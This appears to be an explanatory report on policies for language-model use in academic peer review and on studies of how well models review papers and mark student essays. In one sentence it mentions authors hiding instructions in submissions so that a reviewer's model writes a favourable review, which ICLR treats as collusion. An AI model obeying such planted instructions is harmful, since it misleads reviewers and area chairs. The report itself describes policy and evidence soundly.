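ICLR required reviewers at its 2026 conference to disclose any use of a model, including help with grammar. Under its 2027 rule, *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, a reviewer who uses a model to write or edit any part of a review must also submit the original assessment they wrote themselves and their exchanges with the model. Authors do not see this material, but senior area chairs and programme chairs may use it to check the quality of the review. The policy suggests that reviewers consider submitting their original text instead of using a model.

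Other rules exempt small corrections. Elsevier asks for a short statement naming the tool and its purpose, but does not require one for basic checks of spelling, grammar and punctuation. Sansing explains that PREreview exempts light polishing because a declaration could prejudice readers against people writing in a second language. A reviewer who has a model clean up or translate a whole review must still declare it. ICML's 2026 policy did not require reviewers to declare their use of a model.

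If a reviewer on PREreview declares that they used AI, the platform labels the review "AI-supported", places it in the public domain and leaves it off the reviewer's ORCID record, a public list of a researcher's work. The reviewer therefore loses credit for the review, but failing to declare AI use breaks the platform's code of conduct.

The rules agree most closely on responsibility. Under both ICML policies, reviewers were responsible for everything in their reviews, including anything a model invented. ICLR also holds reviewers responsible for whatever a model writes, even when an author has tricked it. If a hidden instruction produces a favourable review, ICLR treats the result as collusion and holds both the authors and the reviewer accountable.

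### What funders have ruled

Confidentiality matters even more for grant applications, because they describe research that nobody has done yet and a leak could let someone else take the idea. In June 2023 the US National Institutes of Health, the country's main public funder of medical research, barred its reviewers from using language models to analyse applications or write critiques. Its main concern was that nobody could guarantee where such tools send or store the text.

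The US National Science Foundation issued a narrower rule that December. It barred reviewers from uploading proposals or review records to AI tools that the agency had not approved, so the agency could still approve a tool later. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, told its assessors in September 2024 not to use generative AI in assessment at all. All of these rules are two or three years old and the funders may have revised them, so reviewers should check the current versions.

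A ban on reviewers using language models leaves open whether the funder may use one. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain has piloted an algorithm that looks for immature proposals before peer review and suggests removing them. A proposal removed at that stage never reaches an expert reviewer who might have disagreed, so careful checking of each suggestion matters more than it would for a tool that only helps someone word a review.

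### The arguments for a ban and for permission

Confidentiality is a good reason to keep papers out of public chatbots, but it does not justify banning every model. If a reviewer runs a model on their own computer, the paper stays there, and the reviewer can delete it afterwards as ISCA expects. Organisers can't check which tool a reviewer used, as defenders of a ban can point out, but they also can't check whether a reviewer emailed the paper to a friend.

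A more serious objection is about who does the judging. Among reviewers who explained to Kim and colleagues why they had not used a model, 22.2% mentioned independent judgement, ownership or responsibility, and 21.5% distrusted the models' ability. Another 11.8% thought that reviewing was a job for peers however good the models became, as did 22.0% of the area chairs who gave reasons. Better models would address the distrust of their ability, but not the view that authors are owed a review by their peers.

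Still, this objection supports limits on model use more than a ban. Respondents to the same survey also said which activities the rules should allow, assuming everyone complied. In every group, including people who had avoided models themselves, at least 93.3% accepted model help with at least one activity.

The best argument for a complete ban is that reviewers may not keep to limits. Some respondents expected reviewers who could use a model for small tasks to end up using it for the whole review. Agarwal and colleagues also acknowledged that once reviewers may polish their text with a model, organisers can no longer use certain detection tools to find those who went further. A ban is at least clear, and under it any sign of a model's involvement is evidence of a violation.

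But people break bans too. More than a fifth of the ICML reviewers working under one admitted doing so. Bans also burden reviewers who comply. About 40% of respondents to the organisers' surveys said they would be hampered without help with their writing and might stop reviewing altogether. That figure comes from a small group of volunteers answering a hypothetical question, so the real loss could be much smaller. Even a modest loss would hurt a conference that already struggles to find enough reviewers.

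Another reason to permit models is fairness to people who write in a second language. PREreview responds that they are welcome to write in whichever language they prefer, and ICLR says it would rather read unedited thoughts. These answers are reasonable if readers overlook clumsy English. But at a large conference, where an area chair must weigh several reviews of each paper quickly, a fluent review may well carry more weight than an awkward one with better arguments.

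Some reviewers use models because they have too much to do, and several told Kim and colleagues that their workload had led them to rely on a model more than they intended. Permitting this would bring them within the rules but would not give them more time to read. Respondents most often suggested that the organisers assign fewer papers to each reviewer, which would help under either policy but requires more reviewers or fewer submissions.

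Limited permission seems easier to defend than a ban, especially since the choice of policy made almost no difference to scores or decisions in ICML's randomised experiment. But it depends on a line between understanding a paper and judging it, and reviewers often can't tell where that line is.

### Where understanding becomes judging

ICML's permissive policy allows reviewers to ask a model clarifying questions, but not to ask it to identify weaknesses. Suppose a reviewer asks why the third line of a proof follows from an earlier result. This is a clarifying question, but if the model's output is that the line does not follow, the model has identified a weakness. A rule about what reviewers may ask cannot prevent this, because the question is the same whether or not the output identifies a weakness. Kim and colleagues classify checking technical correctness as an activity the policy did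 not address, although two in five reviewers under that policy did it.

Forbidding such checks would let some flaws go uncaught, because human reviewers miss a lot. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at a large machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a deliberately inserted flaw, while GPT-4 could find certain flaws.

A more useful test is whether the reviewer has confirmed what the model found. The quantum information conference QIP comes close to this in its *Policy for AI in Reviewing*, which allows reviewers to rely on AI-generated analysis if they verify it independently, disclose it and use a service that protects the paper's confidentiality. If a model produces a counterexample to a theorem, a competent reviewer can work through it and then make the criticism their own. A model's finding that a proof has no errors is much harder to verify,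 because the only way to confirm it is to check the whole proof, which is the work the reviewer was hoping to avoid.

Searching for related work raises a similar difficulty. ICML lets reviewers ask a model to find overlaps between a submission and earlier papers. A large overlap suggests that the paper isn't original, which can be enough to get it rejected. The model then supplies most of the case for rejection, even though it hasn't explicitly assessed originality.

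When a language model expands a reviewer's notes into prose, it can change what the review claims. If the notes say "no comparison with method X", the model might write a paragraph arguing that the missing comparison undermines the paper's central claim. The reviewer may agree on reading it, but the judgement of how serious the fault is came from the model, and the area chair will rely on that judgement. ICML's suggested order of work reduces this risk because the reviewer writes down a judgement and the reasons for it before going back to the model. ICLR goes further by collecting the original assessment and treating a substantial mismatch with the final review as misrepresentation.

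The rules treat these cases very differently.

| Rules | Checking a step in a proof | Expanding notes into prose | Polishing a finished review |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML, permissive policy | Not addressed | Not addressed | Allowed |
| ICLR, 2026 | Allowed if declared and the paper stays confidential | Allowed if declared | Allowed if declared |
| NeurIPS, main track | Only with the conference's model, on authorised papers | Only with the conference's model, on authorised papers | Only with the conference's model, on authorised papers |
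| Elsevier, as described by Panda | Not allowed if the reviewer has to paste in the proof | Unclear, since the rule refers to a report the reviewer has written | Allowed, and declared if it goes beyond basic corrections |
| QIP | Allowed if verified and declared | Allowed if declared | Allowed if declared |
| PREreview, as described by Sansing | Must be declared | Must be declared if the model composes or structures the whole review | Declared only if the model polishes the whole review |

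Area chairs face the same uncertainty, often with less guidance. ICLR's disclosure rule covers their summaries as well as reviews. In 2026, ICML gave its area chairs no specific instructions on using language models. Of those who explained why they had not used one, 30.5% gave policy-related reasons, such as not knowing whether they were allowed to. Other area chairs had a model combine the reviewers' views, which is closer to judging the paper than much of what ICML forbade its reviewers to do.

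## What model assistance does to reviews and decisions

If language models make reviewers more generous, or lead them to different criticisms, a paper's acceptance could depend on whether its reviewers used one. Comparing reviews by people who chose to use a model with reviews by people who didn't cannot show whether the model caused any difference, because the two groups may differ in other ways, such as how busy they are. Randomised trials avoid this problem by randomly assigning who gets a model or which rule on model use applies.

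### The trial at ICML 2026

ICML had two policies for reviewers, one banning language models and one allowing limited use, which made a randomized trial possible. Authors had accepted limited use for 16,877 papers. Kim and colleagues picked 1,686 of these at random and switched them to the ban, so that only reviewers working without a model could review them. The other 15,191 stayed under the limited-use policy.

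| Average outcome | Switched to the ban | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Paper's score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Length of review | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |
| Area chairs' rating of the review (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. The small gap in acceptance rates could easily be due to chance, although a trial of this size could also miss a real effect of about two percentage points. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. When Kim and colleagues adjusted for length, about half of the difference in ratings disappeared.

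A second comparison casts more doubt on the difference in quality. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned one of the two policies to 1,920 reviewers who had said they would accept either, then looked at 940 papers that had reviews from both groups. Reviewers under the permissive policy again wrote slightly more, by 199 characters. But the two groups gave the same papers practically identical scores, and area chairs rated both groups' reviews equally.

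In the survey that followed the review process, 76.2% of reviewers who used models said that the model had improved their reviews, and 76.3% said that it had saved them time. The trial gives little support to the first belief, at least if area chairs are good judges of quality. It did not measure time savings, which may be the more realistic benefit.

### Why the trial measures a policy

The trial estimates the effect of changing a conference's rule, which is what organisers choosing a rule need to know. It does not estimate the effect of a reviewer using a model, because many reviewers under the ban used one anyway. A paper under the permissive policy could also have some reviewers who were working under the ban. The results for the permissive group do not isolate the effect of limited help either, since 36.5% of the reviewers under that policy who answered the survey reported at least one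 use that it prohibited.

Among the randomised reviewers, the detector Pangram classified 48.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the permissive policy. The ban therefore changed the classification of only about 13 reviews in every 100. If using a model raises a review's score by *d* points, and the policy affects scores in no other way, the two groups' average scores would differ by only 0.13 × *d*.

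The comparison of 940 papers is compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.07 points on the six-point scale. If the share of reviewers using a model differed by 13 percentage points between the groups, model use could change scores by about half a point (0.07 / 0.13) without the trial detecting it. The survey implies a much larger difference in use, from 22.5% of reviewers to 91.5%, which would lower that limit to about 0.1 points. But the survey figures include reviewers who had chosen their policy, so they do not describe the randomised group precisely.

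### Higher scores at ICLR 2024

In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ran the detector GPTZero on all 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024 and estimated that at least 15.8% involved AI assistance. Almost half of the papers received at least one review that the detector flagged. The "lottery" in the title refers to the fact that authors had no say in whether their paper received one.

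The flagged reviews gave scores 0.14 points higher on average than unflagged reviews of the same paper, on a scale from 1 to 10. When the scores of two such reviews differed, the flagged review had the higher one 53.4% of the time.

To compare acceptance rates, the researchers matched each paper that had exactly one flagged review with a paper on a similar topic that had none. Both papers had the same number of reviews, and all but one of their scores were identical. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and a flagged review could be matched with one that had human scores of 5, 6 and 7. Papers with a flagged review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Among borderline papers, whose other scores averaged between 5 and 6, the difference was 4.9 points.

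This was an observational study, so it cannot establish that the model caused the higher scores. Comparing reviews of the same paper removes differences between papers but leaves differences between reviewers. A hurried reviewer might be both more generous and more likely to use a model, and Liang and colleagues found more model-written text close to the deadline. The matched papers may also have differed in quality, so some papers with flagged reviews may have deserved their higher scores. The detector also could not distinguish reviewers who had a model polish their prose from those who had it judge the paper.

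ICML's trial is consistent with these findings. An increase of 0.14 points on ICLR's scale corresponds to roughly 0.08 on ICML's. If the policy affected only 13 reviews in 100, the average score would move by about 0.01, far too little for the trial to detect. It is therefore plausible that model-assisted reviews are slightly lenient. This would hardly change a conference's overall acceptance rate, but it could decide the outcome for some borderline papers.

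### When a model sets the score

Models are much more generous when they review without a human. Fichtl and colleagues had three models review 50 random submissions to ICLR 2026, 21 of which the conference had accepted. They gave the models the same versions that the human reviewers had seen, along with the conference's reviewing guidelines, and turned off web search so that the models could not look up the decisions. The models were GPT-5, OpenAI's proprietary model from August 2025, and Qwen3-VL and Llama 4 Scout, two open models that anyone can download and run.

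| Who gave the scores | Average score | Accepted papers | Rejected papers | Correlation with human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4.3 | 5.18 | 3.65 | – |
| GPT-5 | 6.8 | 7.29 | 6.41 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.9 | 7.95 | 7.86 | 0.13 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.9 | 8.00 | 8.03 | −0.01 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that a model's scores rose and fell exactly in line with the human average, and 0 would mean no linear relation. The open models scored nearly every paper about 8, and their correlations were not statistically significant. No acceptance threshold could make such scores useful, because they barely distinguish one paper from another.

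GPT-5's scores reflected some of the differences that human reviewers saw between papers. Organisers could correct for its overly high scores by subtracting 2.5 points from each, but many would still differ from the reviewers' scores. With only 50 papers, the true correlation between the two sets of scores could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to nearly 0.8.

Human scores are also an imperfect standard. They separate accepted from rejected papers so clearly in part because area chairs relied on them when making recommendations. The comparison covers only three models and one way of prompting them, and newer models may score differently.

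A model's criticisms may also give little support to its verdict. *Beyond Final Decisions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on three collections of past reviews. The models generally predicted decisions better from summaries, criticisms and suggestions taken from human reviews than from those they had generated themselves. A closer analysis found that the generated criticisms and suggestions fitted together fairly well but did not consistently support the final decision. This is a reason to use models for comments and leave the scores to people, as two conferences have done.

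### Automated feedback for reviewers

ICLR 2025 used a language model to comment on reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which looked for vague criticisms, questions that the submitted paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5 each suggested improvements. Further steps merged the suggestions, removed inaccurate or petty ones and formatted the rest. The system cost about 50 cents per review and sent feedback only if it passed automated checks.

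The researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would receive feedback. Reviewers got the feedback about an hour after submitting a review and could ignore it. Authors and area chairs never saw the feedback.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of those in the control group, so the feedback probably prompted about 17 revisions per 100 reviews. Those who revised after feedback added 80 words on average. Authors then wrote responses that were 6% longer, and reviewers' replies were 5.5% longer. Of the papers with at least one review selected for feedback, 32.3% were accepted, compared with 30.8% of papers with none, but this difference was not statistically significant.

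Two AI researchers compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 cases. These cases came only from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the result is weak evidence about the typical review in the trial. The system rarely pointed out misunderstandings of the paper, because its designers had told it to do so only when certain. The trial is good evidence that feedback makes some reviews more specific, but it did not test whether their criticisms became more accurate.

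More specific review comments aren't always better for authors. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The model's feedback pointed out that the paper seemed to contain results for Llama 2, so the reviewer asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. The new question was clearer, but the original concern had already been answered, and the authors now had another experiment to consider.

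### The labelled reviews at AAAI-26

AAAI went further and had a model review the papers themselves. In the first round of its 2026 conference, each of 22,977 papers received one labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI review contained no score or recommendation. The system used GPT-5 and worked through the five stages described earlier: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance.

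Biswas and colleagues also had a second model screen the finished reviews for problems such as offensive language or clues to an author's identity, and people inspected the ones it flagged. AAAI told reviewers in its instructions that a model would also summarise their discussion, but the questionnaires covered only the reviews.

The organisers received 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and chairs, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about a review on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, AI reviews scored better than human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest differences were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54). AI reviews scored worse on overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points), making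 technical errors of their own (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among reviewers and chairs, 46.6% agreed the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

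In written comments, respondents complained most often about the AI reviews' poor assessments of papers' novelty and importance. They also complained about nitpicking, excessive length, misread equations and tables, and a shallow grasp of particular fields.

The survey was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews came from a model, so their opinions of AI may have influenced their ratings. AAAI's AI reviews also made no recommendation to accept or reject, which may have raised their ratings. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study at NeurIPS 2022, found that authors rated reviews recommending rejection of their paper 1.4 points lower, on a seven-point scale, than reviews recommending acceptance. This bias remained after the researchers controlled for the length and quality of the reviews. Consistent with this bias, authors at AAAI favoured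 the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers and chairs did.

The pilot can't show whether the AI reviews changed any decisions, because every paper received one, which left no comparison group. If AAAI had withheld the AI review from a random tenth of papers, it could have compared acceptance rates as ICML did.

Biswas and colleagues tested the system's accuracy separately, on altered copies of papers from AAAI's previous conference. A model inserted 783 errors, one per copy, and another model judged whether each review had found the error.

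| Type of inserted error | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The extra stages clearly helped. The low rate for significance matches the respondents' main complaint. The stage devoted to significance found 53% of the significance errors, but the final review omitted some of its findings, which partly explains the low rate.

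Even the full system missed more than a third of the errors, so an area chair cannot treat a review that reports no errors as evidence that a paper is sound. No human reviewers took the same test, so it does not show whether people would have done better. The test also counted only the inserted errors that a review found, not its false criticisms, so a system that criticized everything would score very well.

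### Do readers prefer better reviews or longer ones?

Most claims that model reviews are better depend on readers' ratings, and readers tend to favour long reviews. Goldberg and colleagues padded ten real reviews without adding information, for instance by repeating the summary in other sections or copying in the paper's abstract, which raised the average length from 268 words to 755. They randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers and area chairs to rate either an original or its padded version.

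The padded reviews scored about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. They also scored higher for understanding the paper, supporting their claims and being constructive, none of which the padding could have improved. The biggest gain was in coverage, at 0.83 points on a five-point scale. Area chairs, whose ratings ICML used to measure quality, were among those who preferred the padded versions.

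How much length matters depends on the study. The permissive policy at ICML made reviews only about 7% longer, but the improvement in ratings was also tiny, so length could account for much of it. At AAAI, the AI reviews' lead of 0.48 points for thoroughness is suspect because thoroughness is close to coverage. Their lead in finding technical errors is more credible because the system also detected many of the errors inserted in a test. AAAI's respondents complained about the length, so extra words did not always help.

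The ICLR 2026 comparison shows the effect of length most clearly. GPT-5's reviews averaged 3,447 words, while the human reviews averaged 454. When Fichtl and colleagues had GPT-5 grade both sets, it gave its own reviews an average of 6.7 out of 7 and the human reviews 3.5. They acknowledge that a model may favour text like its own.

Fichtl and colleagues also found that GPT-5's reviews covered 52% of the weaknesses raised by a paper's human reviewers, while a single human reviewer covered 27% of those raised by the others. But GPT-5 also raised far more weaknesses. When the researchers limited each review to the number of weaknesses an average human reviewer had raised, GPT-5 did about as well as a person.

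A long list can still be useful because an author or area chair may learn of a real flaw that nobody else noticed. In the same study, which also covered papers from *Nature Communications*, GPT-5 found 46% of the human reviewers' concerns that were classified as essential and 12% of the minor ones. But a long list also makes more work for the people who must check the additional items, many of which no human reviewer had raised.

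King and Worthington (2026) make the boldest claim for model reviews in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They found that AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct, even though editors and authors had already judged these human reviews to be unusually good.

Other journal comparisons have had less consistent results. King and Worthington cite one covering 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another, at a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know who wrote each review rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. Differences in the models or measures used could explain the disagreement.

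Model reviews can be useful, and on some measures they already surpass human ones. But a preference for one review over another is weak evidence of better judgement unless the researchers accounted for length. A more convincing test would compare reviews of similar length and have experts check whether each criticism is true and important. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin are addressing part of this at EMNLP 2026 by comparing the usefulness and factual accuracy of AI reviews, according to the university's *Study Details* (2026).

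The experiment at NeurIPS 2026 could help separate the effect of a model from the habits of the people who choose to use one. NeurIPS randomly assigns each of a reviewer's papers to one of three conditions, so it can compare the reviewer's assisted work with the same person's unassisted work. Its logs record how much each reviewer used the model. Area chairs rate the reviews without knowing which condition each was written under.

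NeurIPS had not published any results by early December 2026. The findings will apply most directly to reviewers and authors who agreed to take part. Some reviewers may secretly use another model in the unassisted condition. Area chairs could again rate longer reviews more highly, so the organisers would also need to compare the reviews' accuracy.

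## How accurately language models grade students' work

Researchers can test how well a language model marks students' work by comparing its marks with those trained examiners have already given. Models come close to human markers on short answers with a clear solution. They do much worse on university essays, largely because they give most essays a middling mark. But human markers also disagree about essays, which limits how closely any model could match them.

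### From essay to mark

In the simplest method, a teacher tells the model that it is an experienced examiner, pastes in an essay and asks for a mark. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a May 2026 report from a research project led by the University of Cambridge, tested several additions to this prompt. The teacher can include the full rubric, only the grade boundaries, or neither. The teacher can also tell the model what share of essays usually gets each grade, and warn it not to bunch its marks in the middle. Finally, the teacher can ask for a mark straight away, for a judgement on each criterion first, or for a degree class and then a mark within it. The project tested all 27 combinations on three models.

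A teacher can also give a model sample scripts. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) showed models five sets of physics essays, from some of the weakest to some of the best, with the marks people had given them. The models then marked new essays.

The last step is to calibrate the model's marks by comparing them with human marks on a sample of essays and correcting the rest for any consistent difference. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the OpRaise project. On a sample of 153 essays, Claude marked about four points too low out of 100. Adding 3.9 points to its marks on the other 608 essays cut its average error from 7.4 points to 6.7.

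Adding the full rubric to the prompt made none of the three models more accurate, and it increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 points. Telling the models how grades were usually distributed reduced the errors of Claude and Gemini by about half a point, but warning them against bunching marks helped none of them. Each model also did best with a different prompt, so a university that changes models can't assume its old prompt will still work.

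### What the measures of agreement hide

British universities usually mark essays out of 100. A mark of 70 or more is a first, 60–69 an upper second, 50–59 a lower second and 40–49 a third. In an invented example, a human and a model mark the same four essays.

| Essay | Human mark | Human class | Model mark | Model class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | First | 66 | Upper second |
| B | 65 | Upper second | 62 | Upper second |
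| C | 55 | Lower second | 58 | Lower second |
| D | 45 | Third | 54 | Lower second |

The model has put two of the four essays in the wrong class. A university that checked only the average would miss this, because both sets of marks average 60.

*Exact agreement* is the share of essays that get the same result from both markers. Here it is zero for marks and 50% for classes. It doesn't measure the size of the disagreements, so model marks of 74 and 30 for essay A would count as equally wrong.

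The *correlation* between the two sets of marks is 1 because the model's marks follow a straight line. Each is 60 + 0.4 × (human mark − 60). Correlation therefore doesn't show whether a model marks everyone too harshly or squeezes the marks together. Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the essays, has the same weakness.

Researchers on essay marking most often report *quadratic weighted kappa* (QWK), which penalises large disagreements more than small ones and allows for agreement by chance:

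QWK = 1 − (Σ *wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ*) / (Σ *wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ*), where *wᵢⱼ* = (*i* − *j*)²

*Oᵢⱼ* is the share of essays that the human put in grade *i* and the model in grade *j*. *Eᵢⱼ* is the share expected if the model's grades were shuffled randomly among the essays. In the example, the human and model grades match on two essays and differ by one class on the other two, so the average squared difference is 0.5. Random shuffling would give an average of 1.5. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.5/1.5, or 0.67.

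*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) quotes a guideline that counts values from 0.61 to 0.80 as "good" agreement. Agreement in that range can still include errors as serious as the one that lost essay A a First. The same average error also produces a lower quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) when the students' work is all of similar quality than when it is more varied.

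A small average error can also mislead. After seeing the sample scripts, the models tested by Yeadon and colleagues gave physics essays marks that, averaged across models, were only 3.2 points from the average human mark, while two human markers typically differed by 6.8 points. Yet the models' ranking of the essays had almost no correlation with the human ranking (0.03). The models had learned what marks essays on this course tend to get, but they couldn't identify which essays the markers thought were better.

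### University essays in the OpRaise study

For the OpRaise study, 125 students from Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan University volunteered 761 psychology essays they had written for their degrees between 2022 and 2025. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark the essays, and also combined the three models' marks into a weighted average. OpRaise reported these results for the combined marks.

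| University | Same degree class as human | Average difference in marks | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

The University of Cambridge's press release, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, reported that the models matched the human class "around half the time". That is about right if each of the three universities counts equally. But Manchester Metropolitan supplied 456 of the essays, so the models matched the human class on only about 44% of all essays.

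Even these figures make the models look somewhat more accurate than they are. Human markers had given an upper second to about 36% of the Manchester Metropolitan essays in the final test, so someone who gave every essay there an upper second without reading it would have matched the human class about as often as the models did. At Cambridge, the same method would have matched the human class for 53% of essays, and the models did better than that.

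The main problem was that the models compressed the range of marks. When human marks for two essays differed by ten points, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 points on average. Corsi and colleagues found that the combined marks were about 12 points too low for Firsts and about 12 points too high for essays below 50. For essays that people had marked between 60 and 64, they were less than two points too low.

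A second human examiner would show part of this pattern. An essay that one examiner gives 78 may be a good essay that the examiner overrated rather than an excellent one, so another examiner will on average give it a bit less. But the second examiner's marks would normally be spread about as widely as the first's, whereas the models' marks had only 46% to 83% of the human spread, depending on the model and university.

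Compression is hard to correct after grading. Stretching the models' marks to match the spread of the human marks raised QWK, but it also magnified the models' mistakes. The average error was about a point larger than when the researchers corrected only for harshness. Using several models did not solve the problem either, because all three erred in the same direction on 63% of essays, compared with about 19% if their errors had been independent. The models also agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with human graders.

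Marking the essays again would not reveal the errors either. When OpRaise had the models re-mark 100 essays over five days, Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%.

OpRaise also reported that the models gave higher marks to essays that were longer or had a wider vocabulary, more complex sentences and more words connecting ideas. It described these features' relation to human marks as broadly negligible. In the later paper, however, length and vocabulary also predicted the human marks, length about as strongly as it predicted the models' marks. Only sentence complexity clearly predicted the models' marks but not the human ones.

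Features of the writing, together with the university, explained about a third of the variation in each model's marks but only 11% of the variation in human marks. The models may have marked students down for a plain style, but students who write complex sentences may also do other things that the models reward.

It remains unclear why the models did so much worse at Manchester Metropolitan. In the press release, the researchers suspected that its wider range of grades was the cause. Corsi and colleagues later calculated that the mix of grades explained only about an eighth of the difference in average error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge. Even for essays graded in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 points at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge. Differences in the assignments, the students' writing or the consistency of the human marking could account for the rest.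 A good result at one university is therefore weak evidence that the models will grade accurately at another.

OpRaise suggests that models could instead check human marks, with any large difference triggering a review. This is less useful because models compress marks toward the middle of the scale. Suppose a university reviews every essay on which the human and the model differ by more than ten points. Many Firsts would go to review even though the human mark was right. But if a careless examiner gave a brilliant essay 63, the model would probably give it a similar mark, so the error wouldn't trigger a review.

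### Do models mark too high or too low?

The OpRaise models marked about one to four points lower than people on average. *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, August 2026) mostly found that models marked higher than people. The study tested two versions of ChatGPT on 50 first-year bioscience essays, using four set-ups for each version. Some set-ups supplied only the rubric, while others added examples of human marks, with or without the markers' comments.

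ChatGPT's average mark was higher than the human average in seven of the eight cases, by up to 7.3 points, although one of these increases could be due to chance. In the eighth case it was 3.6 points lower. The largest increases came when Kay and colleagues gave ChatGPT the rubric and then all the essays one after another in the same chat. They could not explain this, but a teacher with many essays to grade might easily use it the same way.

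Although the averages differed, the models' marks were compressed in the same way. Kay and colleagues estimated that a model would give about 66 to an essay that people marked at 50, and about 67 to one they marked at 80. Differences between model and human marks were larger on some criteria than overall. In one set-up, ChatGPT gave 16 points more than people did for content, and in another it gave eight points fewer for presentation.

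Without sample scripts, the models marked the physics essays about 14 points lower than people did, and their marks varied more than human marks, partly because some models were much harsher than others. With sample scripts, the models' average mark came within about two points of the human average, and their marks varied less than human marks.

These results are easier to reconcile if a model has no fixed level of generosity. The prompts that OpRaise chose for its main test all included the usual distribution of human marks, which indicated roughly where the average should be. The physics models had no such guide until they were given the samples. The bioscience researchers also used the ordinary ChatGPT website and picked essays to cover a wide range of marks.

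### Comparing two essays at a time

No More Marking, a company that runs writing assessments for schools, first asked models to mark each piece of writing separately. The models made "baffling errors", according to its *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*. The company then switched to comparative judgement, in which a judge reads two pieces and chooses the better one.

A statistical method then turns many such choices into a scale. *Pair2Score* (2026) describes the Bradley–Terry model as a classic method for this. Bradley–Terry gives each essay a quality score, so that the chance of essay A beating essay B is *eᵃ*/(*eᵃ* + *eᵇ*), where *a* and *b* are their scores. If A would beat B three times out of four, A's score is about 1.1 higher than B's. The method looks for the scores that best fit all the choices, so it can place two essays on the same scale even if they were never compared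 directly. Someone must still decide where on that scale each grade begins.

The company's first trial covered 5,251 pupils in their first year of secondary school. Schools Week, an education newspaper, reported that the AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 human decisions. In an earlier assessment, human judges had agreed with each other 87% of the time. After a year of using AI judges, Christodoulou and Wheadon reported that the AI agreed with humans 82–83% of the time, and humans agreed with each other about 85% of the time. They also found that many of the biggest disagreements came from people pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting.

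Christodoulou and Wheadon are the company's director of education and chief executive, so they have a commercial interest in these results. The figures are plausible, but they do not mean that the AI would give 82% of pupils the right grade. Guessing would get half the decisions right, and the choice is easy when one piece is much better than the other. In the example of the four essays, the model would choose correctly in all six pairs and still put two essays in the wrong class.

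If the marks follow a bell curve, the OpRaise results imply that the combined models put about three quarters of pairs in the same order as the human marks at Cambridge, and a little under two thirds at Manchester Metropolitan. Both figures are lower than No More Marking's. But the gap doesn't show that comparison is the better method, because children's responses to one short task may differ more obviously than undergraduate essays do.

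Tests are more informative when they use both methods, marking answers separately and comparing them in pairs, on the same work. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites a test on essays by learners of English, in which a small open model's quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure of agreement, rose from 0.02 to 0.63 when it compared pairs. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a test in which practising lawyers judged answers written at three levels of quality. The lawyers' comparisons recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely did. GPT-5.4's rankings also matched the lawyers' more closely when it compared pairs. On American law exams, however, a model that compared pairs with the help of a rubric did no better than one that marked answers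 separately.

Part of the advantage of comparing essays may come from having more judgements of each one. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, studied GCSE English essays that people had both compared and marked several times. They concluded that the number of judgements could explain any benefit of comparison. A model can easily make extra judgements, but these don't remove its systematic errors.

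### How much human markers disagree

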